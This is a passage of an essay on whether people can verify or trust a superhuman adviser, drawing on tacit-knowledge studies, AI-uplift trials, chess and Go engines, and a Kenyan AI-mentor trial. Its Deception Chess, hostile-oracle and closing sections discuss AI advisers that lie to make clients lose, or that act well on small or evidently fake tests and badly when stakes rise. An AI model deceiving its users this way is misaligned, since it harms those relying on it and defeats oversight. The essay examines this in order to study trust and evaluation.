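- **Collective** tacit knowledge, in the summary by Taber, is located in society and not in any one person. Riding a bicycle through city traffic takes this as well as balance, because the rider has to know what local drivers expect.

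Nearly everything missing from the laser papers was relational. A patient superhuman writer could have told readers to keep the lead short and not to worry about the electrodes. But it would have needed to understand the laser better than the builders did. One builder told Collins that he had four theories of how the laser worked and that they contradicted each other. The writer would also have needed to answer readers' questions. By 1974 one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory trying to follow it began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Even the right amount of grease might be put in writing, if somebody weighed it.

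The writer could describe everything the rider's body does to keep its balance, and the reader would still have to practise, though a good description might shorten the practice. Collective knowledge is even harder to convey in writing. The writer could describe how drivers in Naples behave this year, but their habits change, and no list of rules covers every case a cyclist will meet. People learn this kind of knowledge by living among those who have it.

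### Pointing the laser at a wall

It was easy to check whether a laser worked, even though nobody could write down how to build one. Physics Today reports Collins as saying that the infrared beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, so a physicist who doubted the Canadians could test a finished laser by pointing it at a wall. The checkable-only rule would therefore do little harm here, because it would let a superhuman mind hand over a working laser, or instructions that people could try. People already bought know-how in the form of finished lasers. Two Canadian firms manufactured them, and one British laboratory bought one after its own attempt failed.

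The sapphire measurement was also a good test, though less obviously. Many faults drain energy from a vibrating crystal, but hardly any accidental fault makes it ring for longer, so a high reading was unlikely to be a mistake. It could have been fraudulent, and Collins notes that cheating would have been very easy, for instance by putting a false time scale on the chart. The Glasgow group could rule out fraud once they had made the measurement themselves.

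In both cases people learned much more from success than from failure. A proof checker rejects a formal proof only when something is wrong with the proof, but a laser built from instructions may fail because the instructions are wrong or because the builder set it up wrongly, for example by putting the capacitor on the bench. By January 1999 the Glasgow group had never seen a high Q in sapphire, and had failed to get one from a crystal that was supposed to have it, but they carried on because they trusted Chekhov.

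Asked why, the group's leader said that after working with someone for a week "you either trust them or you don't". He also gave a better reason, which was that Chekhov would predict that a certain change would make things worse, and when they made it, things got worse. These predictions gave Chekhov a track record, meaning past success on questions whose answers later became known, and everyone in the room could check it. People could use small predictions like these to decide how long to persevere with a superhuman mind's instructions, and they would be a much better guide than a feeling that it was trustworthy.

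### When trying it is not enough

A device that works today can still have a hidden defect. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a team of staff programmed a four-legged robot to find a green beach ball. Their program did well in testing, but the robot at first had trouble finding the ball on green artificial grass. The team discovered this the same day, but a bad weld may take years to fail, and a hostile designer could choose a defect that appears only in conditions nobody is likely to test.

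Trying something can also be dangerous. The same team told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. A nuclear reactor can't be stopped so easily, and a patient may die before surgeons learn that a new technique is bad. People can begin with simulations, animals or small-scale models, but these are partial checks, because the real thing may behave differently.

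Sometimes people can't agree whether a device works. Collins had planned to compare the TEA laser with the early gravitational-wave detectors. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed that his detector had found waves, but other physicists doubted it. As Collins explained to Physics Today, they couldn't tell whether a detector was working, because they disagreed about whether a working detector ought to find anything. Repeating the experiment didn't settle this, since they also disagreed about what counted as repeating it properly. A laboratory that learned to build such a detector from a superhuman mind would have had the same difficulty, because the machine would have produced readings but nothing like the smoking wall to show that it worked.

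### Learning practical work from an AI

A language model resembles the people who had all the particulars of the TEA laser but had never built one. But two failed attempts in the early 1970s are weak evidence that a teacher without that experience must fail, and the model has read far more than those people had. By early 2025, AI systems were outperforming specialists on written biology tests, but METR (2026) observed that it was unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work.

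*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The trial found no advantage from AI, but with so few people finishing, it could easily have missed one.

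AI made a clearer difference when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The contrast with the laboratory trial is consistent with the idea that novices at the bench lack know-how. But it isn't strong evidence, because the two studies set different tasks and very few people in the laboratory trial finished.

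The UK's AI Security Institute takes a more favourable view of AI's usefulness in the lab. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". We can't tell from this how many would have succeeded without one, which a randomized trial measures. The models in Hong's trial are also more than a year old, and a repeat with current ones might give a different result.

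Project Fetch was also a randomized comparison, but a tiny one. Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. But people on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software.

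That guess points to a weakness in all these comparisons as tests of teaching. Participants could use the AI while they worked, so a good result could mean that they had learned something or that they had followed directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students that separated the two. Students with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better than others on practice problems, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Mathematics exercises are very different from building a laser, but in either subject a student who lets the tutor do the practice has the same problem working without it.

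An AI that makes the learner do the work may do better. In a trial described in the same review, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, roughly enough to move an average person ahead of five in six of their peers. This is closer to what Chekhov did in Glasgow, where he watched the group work and told them what to change.

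People may also stop asking AI for lessons if it can do the job. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the robot to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. The model finished four tasks in less than ten minutes, compared with 181 and 361 minutes for the human teams. It could not get the robot to nudge the ball back to the starting point, which people had managed with a hand controller after some practice. A robot that fetches is easier to check than a lesson in robotics, because anyone can see whether the ball comes back. But its owners will not have learned any robotics, and they may be slow to work out why it stops in front of a green ball on green grass.

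## Strategic judgment in chess and Go

A chess engine is easy to test, because anyone can see whether it wins. But people who consult an engine usually want to know what to play in a particular position, and they can rarely check its answer as easily.

### Why a strong move rarely has a proof

A player can sometimes prove that a move is right. If White can play a move and then checkmate on the next turn whatever Black replies, the proof lists each of Black's replies with a mating move against it. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a patient beginner can check the whole list. If Black replies five times before the mate, the proof has to cover about 24 million sequences of replies, and with ten replies, about 590 trillion.

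A strong player skips most replies because they are obviously bad, but calling a reply obviously bad is a judgment. Most good moves lead to a slightly better position rather than a forced mate, and the value of that position depends on everything that could happen afterwards. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) points out that today's computers can't solve chess by brute force. They have solved only endgames with few pieces, such as those in a well-known database of positions with at most six.

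People have the engine's track record instead of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In a 100-game match announced in 2017, it beat Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Anyone can replay such games and confirm the results.

AlphaZero's record is a good reason to bet on it in its next game, but a weaker reason to believe that any particular move is best. A player can win despite several poor moves, and engines sometimes evaluate closely related positions inconsistently. A strict reading of the checkable-only rule would let people run the match and count the wins, but a player could not accept an engine's move on trust in a game that mattered. Professionals would notice this restriction because they have used engines to prepare for games for decades.

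### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A player who understood AlphaZero's ideas would not need to take its moves on trust. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. As the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, more than 16,000 in some layers. The researchers represent a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, defined by a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

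To find the weights without knowing what the concept is, the researchers compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line from the same search. They look for the smallest total weights that give the preferred line the higher score at every step, which leaves most of the weights at zero. When AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, they look for weights that give that line the lower score instead. They drew their positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because an idea that separates two such strong players is unlikely to be elementary.

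Many of the directions found in this way apply to just one position or stand for something people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It learned much faster than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

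They also tested each concept for novelty by trying to rebuild its direction from the main directions in the network's activations, once with activations from AlphaZero's games and once with those from games between human grandmasters. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This test removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. Passing is evidence that an idea belongs more to AlphaZero's play than to human play, but it doesn't prove that no human has had the idea.

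The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
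|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which tempted Black to push a pawn, and then retreated to the same square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king, though it looks harmless. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position, but this sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

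The researchers doubt that their descriptions fully capture such concepts, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The grandmasters had to learn this from examples, much as the Glasgow physicists learned how much grease to use.

The experiment was tiny and had no control group. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the sessions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. A second group of grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to rule this out. The scoring is a more basic limitation for anyone worried about trust. The test counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so it measured whether the players had learned to choose moves as AlphaZero does. Players who had been taught a bad idea would have scored just as well. In chess, they could later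 find out whether the idea was good by playing it in real games and counting the results.

### What professional Go players learned

Four people and a few dozen puzzles are too few to show whether engines have improved human play in general, but the records of professional Go contain much more data. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, who later said that its moves had made him question whether the moves he knew were right.

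In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the engine's choice. By this measure, professional play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

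Memorising the engines' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but not all of it. About 60 percent of the moves in the data differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves after move 20 also improved, and by that point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also became better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choice, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

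They improved particularly at original moves. Before the engines arrived, the first original move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

KataGo made these evaluations, and the players had been training with similar engines. If such engines share a blind spot, players who acquired it would have been rated more highly. The players' own results can't show whether they really improved, because professionals mostly play each other, and half of them still lose when they all improve together. But KataGo has a record of winning games, which makes its evaluations more credible than those of an adviser without one.

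An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), is more informative about how the players learned. It analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. AlphaGo's games showed people only its moves. Leela Zero, an open-source engine released in October 2017, let players set up any position and see their estimated chance of winning and how the engine would continue after each alternative. In the 19 months between AlphaGo's games and Leela Zero's release, the quality of the professionals' moves hardly changed. It clearly improved after the release, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. Professionals doing military service without access to the engines showed no improvement.

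Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the engine's reasoning and not from its actions alone. This is plausible, but Leela Zero's output was numbers and sequences of moves, with no reasons in words, and players could query it about their own games as often as they liked. The laser builders had needed the same kind of help when they phoned a laboratory whose laser worked. The players may also have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's games, and professionals serving as soldiers have less time to practise than others. The study can't fully separate these explanations.

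*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) complicates this account by covering a longer period. It examines professional games from 1980 to 2026 using a measure called strategic tension. The researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of the board, added a stone at a random point, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas were affected together. Strategic tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, and it is high when one move can affect several fights at once.

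Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its pre-2008 level. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began at about the time of early programs such as Crazy Stone, which searched by sampling possible continuations. But Crazy Stone was then much weaker than a top professional, so the timing is only slight evidence that professionals were learning from it.

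Tension describes a style of play, and more of it isn't always better. Among amateurs, it falls as players get stronger, and players who move at random produce more of it than professionals do. So tension could rise from 2008 even though the other study found that the quality of moves stayed flat until 2016. AlphaGo still seems to have made a large difference, but professional Go was already changing when it arrived.

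### Advisers who may be lying

All these engines were designed to win, and their users could rely on that. An equally skilful adviser might want its client to lose. In 2023 a few chess players explored this possibility in two informal games they called Deception Chess. In each game, a weak player faced a computer opponent while three stronger players sent advice by text. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. The organiser wanted to model people who depend on advice from AI systems that may be deceiving them.

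The weak player won the first game. The organiser thought this was largely because the liars spent the first half recommending good moves to gain the player's trust. He won without identifying the honest adviser, and at the end he put a 70 percent probability on one of the liars being honest. The honest adviser had also made mistakes, and once argued for a queen move that a liar rightly opposed. Later the honest adviser found a strong pawn push, but it looked like a sacrifice and the others were too suspicious to accept it.

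In the second game, a beginner played Black with advice from much stronger players. Before Black's 22nd move, his knight was attacking a rook, and each queen could capture the other. One of the liars told him to take the rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out, and the beginner took the rook immediately. White captured his queen and gave checkmate twelve moves later. If the beginner had exchanged queens first, his knight could have taken the rook on the next move.

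The immediate effect of that advice was checkable. A beginner who knows how a queen moves needs only a minute to see that taking the rook loses the queen, but this player didn't think he had that long. The organiser was more worried about the rest of the game. The gap in skill was so large that the advisers could hardly discuss any line of play beyond a move or two, so they fell back on general strategic ideas, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify a suggestion against the liars' alternatives. An adviser who says that a move wins a rook has to show how, but a false claim that a move improves the long-term prospects of the pieces can sound as convincing as a true one.

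Two games are weak evidence. Each game had a three-hour limit, including the debates. The beginner was confused about chess notation, and at least once he played a move his advisers hadn't suggested. He also thought only one of them was lying. Nobody tested how he would have done with three honest advisers, or with none, so the liars may not have been the reason he lost.

One reader objected that confusion shouldn't count as a flaw in the experiment, because people advised by a far more capable AI will also be confused, and preventing their mistakes is part of an honest adviser's job. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict how such advice would turn out, but it doesn't help measure how much damage the lies did. That would require the same player to play many games with and without lying advisers.

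Miller and colleagues had proposed a more systematic version two years earlier. A player would receive advice from a chess oracle, an AI that can only send and receive messages, without knowing whether the advice was meant to help the player win or lose. They suggested training four AI systems together: the player, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent. People could take the player's place once the oracles were good enough. The main goal would be to measure how high the probability that the oracle is friendly must be for the player to benefit from listening to it.

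Some invented figures illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose the two opponents are equally strong, so a player who ignores the oracle wins half the time. A player who always obeys it wins 95 percent of games if it is friendly and 5 percent if it is hostile, so obeying helps only if the oracle is more likely to be friendly than hostile. Now suppose the player follows only suggestions whose point they can see, and wins 70 percent of games with a friendly oracle and 40 percent with a hostile one. Listening then helps if the chance of a friendly oracle is above one third. The player can benefit from a less trustworthy oracle this way, but wins 25 fewer games in every 100 than they would by always obeying a friendly one. Nobody knows the real figures, but the proposed experiment could supply them for chess.

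Miller and colleagues expected both hostile and friendly oracles to need a good grasp of human psychology. A hostile oracle has to find moves that look good but turn out badly, and if it earns trust with too many strong moves, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without help. Something like this may have happened in the first game of Deception Chess. The best move can look absurd to a human, so a friendly oracle may do better to recommend a weaker move that the player will believe. The honest adviser in that first game wondered afterwards whether they had done this too little. A friendly oracle also cannot earn trust just by saying it is friendly, since a hostile one can say the same.

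The organiser of Deception Chess never ran more than the two games. A reader suggested giving all the roles to language models with access to chess engines of different strengths. That could easily produce hundreds of games, but it would show how well language models detect liars, and people might be better or worse at it.

Another reader doubted that chess was a hard enough test, because advisers with plenty of time could play out the disputed lines on a board, which would favour the honest adviser.

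### When an expert's judgment deserves trust

Long before these experiments, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when people should trust an expert who can't explain a judgment. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree, but reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

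They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to the situation, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Masters are thought to need about 10,000 hours of practice, in which they learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Poker also qualifies, because a skilled player's bets pay off over time even though luck decides many hands.

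Experts can meet the conditions without being able to say what they know. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A training programme then taught those signs to new nurses.

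An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, which would have made his track record look excellent.

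Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their reasoning also applies to a machine that learns from experience. AlphaZero had fixed rules, a clear result at the end of every game, and far more practice than any human could get. A superhuman mind might also detect regularities too faint for human experts and so be skilled in a field where they are not, but its users would still need their own feedback to find out whether it was. The two conditions concern only skill, so an oracle could meet both and still want its client to lose.

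Business and politics meet the conditions much less well than games do. *Expertise*, a text on decision-making in companies, gives the example of a manager who has to judge whether a merger is attractive. Even if reliable cues exist, few managers will go through enough mergers with clear results to learn them. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting fails the first condition too, because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

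Games also make it possible to examine the alternatives to a decision. KataGo could grade 5.8 million moves because each position was on record and it could estimate what would have followed from a different move. Players who doubt an engine's advice can set up the position again, try their own move and see what happens. A company that has bought its rival can't go back and see how the next ten years would have gone without the purchase.

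## Business advice: a trial with entrepreneurs

A shopkeeper who cuts prices can't find out what they would have earned that month at the old prices either. But there are many more shopkeepers than mergers, so researchers can give an adviser to some shopkeepers and not to others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial with small businesses in Kenya.

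### The Kenyan trial

The researchers advertised for participants on Facebook in May 2023 and kept the 640 business owners who completed three surveys. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. The owners sold food or clothes, kept chickens or ran internet cafés, and nine in ten made between about $15 and $340 a month.

A lottery gave 322 of the business owners an AI mentor and put the other 318 in a control group. The mentor was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, and owners reached it through WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to advise Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. They also warned the owners that its advice might be wrong. Those who used it received about two dozen suggestions on average.

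The control group got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that such guides almost never help, so they served as a placebo. Giving both groups a resource and regular reminders to use it made the AI group less likely to report better figures just to please the researchers.

Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit in four more surveys. On average, the AI made no detectable difference. One estimate in the 2024 draft was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

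The researchers compared stronger and weaker businesses, as they had planned in advance. According to the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that started below the median did nearly 10 percent worse because of the AI, while those above it may have done over 15 percent better. (The draft put the loss at 8 percent.) The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. If the AI had no effect on the stronger businesses, chance would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time, above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

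Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners, 41 percent of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with the AI. Stronger owners more often reported changes that suited their particular business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This explanation is plausible but exploratory. Access to the AI was assigned by lottery, but owners chose which suggestions to follow, so the trial can't show that the discounts caused the losses.

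AI often helps weaker workers most on narrower tasks. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes a study at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who had performed below average gained more than the others. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to work on as well as how to do it.

### What one owner could learn

A milk seller in the trial asked the AI what else to sell. It suggested tea, cereal, bread, sweeteners and other dairy products, and the seller tried yogurt. Customers didn't take to it, and the seller later told the AI that it hadn't worked. This result doesn't show that the advice was bad, because a sensible gamble can lose, and bread might have sold even worse. The AI had also recommended starting with a small quantity, and the conversation doesn't show whether the seller did.

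Success is just as hard to interpret. According to figures from Otis and colleagues, average monthly profit in the AI group rose 37 percent, from 19,010 Kenyan shillings before the trial to 25,987 during it. Profits in the control group also rose, by 28 percent, and the difference between the two increases is small enough to be due to chance. Even so, an owner in the AI group whose profits had grown by a third would naturally credit the new mentor.

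People judge decisions by their results even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in their 1988 paper *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision higher when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the odds were the same. The students felt they should ignore the outcome.

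Ignoring outcomes would be a mistake with a superhuman adviser, because its users can't see everything it knew and outcomes are some evidence of its skill. A single outcome is very weak evidence, though. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations succeed 55 percent of the time and a useless one's succeed 50 percent. Someone who thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or useless, and then sees one success, should raise the probability that it is good from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

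### What random assignment tests

The mentor's effect on an owner is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is what the owner would earn with the mentor and Y₀ is what the same owner would earn without it. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same owner. But a lottery makes the AI group and the control group alike on average, even in ambition and other traits that nobody measured. The control group's average earnings therefore estimate what the AI group would have earned on average without the mentor, and subtracting them from the AI group's average estimates the mentor's average effect. This calculation doesn't require anyone to judge the mentor's suggestions or trust the mentor.

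Comparisons are much less reliable without random assignment. Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* reports a November 2026 study of a Chinese shopping platform. Small sellers who adopted the platform's AI tools had monthly sales about 52 percent higher than similar sellers who didn't. The researchers matched the two groups carefully, but the sellers who adopted the tools may already have been about to expand.

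Researchers can test human advisers in the same way. Market Business News' *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment* describes a randomized trial with 930 entrepreneurs. Those paired with volunteer marketers had monthly profits about 36 percent higher than the control group's.

Detecting a modest effect takes many decisions. Suppose that half of all decisions succeed without the adviser and 55 percent succeed with it. Researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, with a threshold that a useless adviser would cross only 5 percent of the time. With n decisions in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

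√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / n] = √(0.4975 / n)

The threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 percent chance of crossing it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

n = 2.80² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That is more than 3,100 decisions across the two groups. The Kenyan trial could use only 640 owners partly because it measured amounts of money instead of successes and failures, and surveyed each owner repeatedly. Even so, it could have missed a modest average gain.

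An overall average can also mislead the person who needs advice. Someone who read only the main result in Kenya would have concluded that the AI was harmless, and a struggling owner who relied on this could have lost money. The researchers make this point in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A struggling owner needs the average for struggling owners, but dividing the sample into such groups leaves fewer people for each estimate.

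A strict version of the checkable-only rule would still exclude every suggestion the mentor made. A looser version might admit an adviser if a randomized trial had shown that it helped similar people on average. Owners who followed its next suggestion would be trusting its record, much as chess players trust an engine.

### Newer trials

The Kenyan trial used GPT-4, and today's models are far more capable, so its figures are a poor guide to what a current AI mentor would do. David Holtz, one of the researchers, estimated that the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant once built. He also told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would help nearly everyone. He may be right about that, but the trials that could show it are still under way or their results are not yet out.

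*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a trial in which half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala get an AI mentor that helps them understand their customers and increase demand. The Mendoza School of Business says its researchers will follow sales and profits for a year. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) has a final survey planned for 2027.

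A trial in Tanzania has a more informative design. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026), in *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, divide people into four groups, which get a voice-based AI, digital training, both or neither. This design can separate the effect of the AI from that of the training. However, the main outcomes are borrowing, financial literacy and business skills, all of which can improve without a person earning more.

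Longer trials matter because early effects can disappear. Market Business News' *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* describes a course that about 2,800 Kenyan business owners could take by text message. Their knowledge and practices had improved after three months, but after a year the researcher could detect no difference from the control group. Otis and colleagues stopped after about two months, so nobody knows whether the gains and losses in their trial lasted. The drawback of following owners for a year is that the model being tested is at least a year old by the time the results are reported.

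### What makes a decision strategic

The Kenyan owners asked mostly about decisions they could change again within weeks. A large company's strategy is harder to change because many other decisions depend on it. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) works out what might happen if an AI set that strategy. He builds on a theory by Eric van den Steen, who defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices".

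On this theory, a decision is strategic if the right choice isn't obvious beforehand, others can rely on the company to stick to it, and it strongly affects what they should do. Choosing to sell luxury furniture meets the last condition, unlike choosing the colour of the office carpet, because the factory, wages and advertising all have to fit a luxury product.

In Gans's model, the revenue from decision k is

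Rₖ = αₖ[dₖ is right on its own] + Σ γₖₗ[dₖ fits dₗ]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The number αₖ is the value of making the right choice considered alone, and γₖₗ is the value of making it fit another decision.

Suppose a furniture maker has to choose a market and a production method. Considered separately, luxury is the better market and a large factory is the better method. Each of these choices earns 3, and a market and method that suit each other earn another 10. If one manager chooses luxury and another chooses the large factory, the company earns only 6, because mass production doesn't suit luxury furniture. If a strategist announces that the company will sell luxury furniture, and the production manager switches to small workshops, the company earns 13. Selling cheap furniture from the large factory would also earn 13.

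An AI could therefore help in two ways, by making better individual choices or by getting everyone's choices to fit together. The second works only if managers believe the company will carry out the strategy. Gans finds that formal authority adds most when managers disagree with the strategist, and matters less as the strategist becomes more credible. He deliberately caricatures AI as better than people where data are plentiful and worse in novel situations. His model shows what follows from that assumption but is not evidence for it, and a superhuman AI might be better than people in both kinds of situation.

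The furniture example also shows why checking a strategy piece by piece can go wrong. An auditor who examined only the production decision would reject the small workshops, although they are part of one of the two best plans. If the company prospered, its owners couldn't tell whether the adviser had found an unusually good plan or had just persuaded everyone to follow the same plan.

### Mergers, wars and constitutions

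Suppose a lottery decided which ten of twenty companies got an AI's advice on a merger, and that half of all mergers succeed without the advice and all succeed with it. The trial would still have about a 38 percent chance of missing the 5 percent significance threshold on the standard exact test, because it would miss whenever six or more of the ten unadvised mergers succeeded. Real advice would be less than perfect, and twenty willing companies would be hard to find.

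Adding more cases helps only if they resemble each other. A car wash in Nairobi is a reasonable guide to the next car wash, but we can learn little about a merger of two hospitals from a merger of two airlines. Gans quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that some situations are "far too unique" for statistics to offer any guidance. Managers see too few mergers to learn from, and anyone testing their adviser would have the same problem. A constitution is even harder to judge, because its effects may take decades to appear and citizens may disagree about whether they are good.

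Rivals also make advice harder to test. Otis and colleagues could rule out that their results came from one participant's AI affecting another participant's business. But if every shop on a street followed the same advice to cut prices, they might all earn less, and a trial that advised only a few of them wouldn't show this. In a war, the enemy can study the advice that worked last time and prepare for it, so its past success may make it fail next time. Governments seeking advice often have few comparable cases and also face opponents who react.

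### Behaving well in the trial

Suppose an adviser has helped thousands of small businesses in randomized trials, and a large company now wants to consult it about a merger. Its skill may not carry over, because choosing detergent for a car wash does little to prepare it for valuing an airline. It may also behave differently because more is at stake. A hostile adviser could give excellent advice on small decisions for years, then bad advice on a decision that matters. The liars in the first Deception Chess game similarly gave excellent advice for the first half of the game. A larger trial wouldn't expose this, because every decision in it would still be small.

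If the company tested the adviser with an invented merger, a superhuman adviser might notice that the documents were fake, which would give it a strong reason to answer well. If the company instead asked about a real merger and ignored the answer, it would learn what the adviser recommends when the stakes are high, but not whether the recommendation was good.

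## Long-range forecasts: a tournament on extinction

Most forecasts are easier to test than advice on a merger, because nobody has to know what would have happened otherwise. People can wait until the forecast date and check whether the event happened. But that date may be eighty years away, and for some forecasts even waiting that long would settle very little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a large tournament on threats to humanity, with some questions reaching to 2100.

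### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that resolve (are settled by events) within about two years. The other 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

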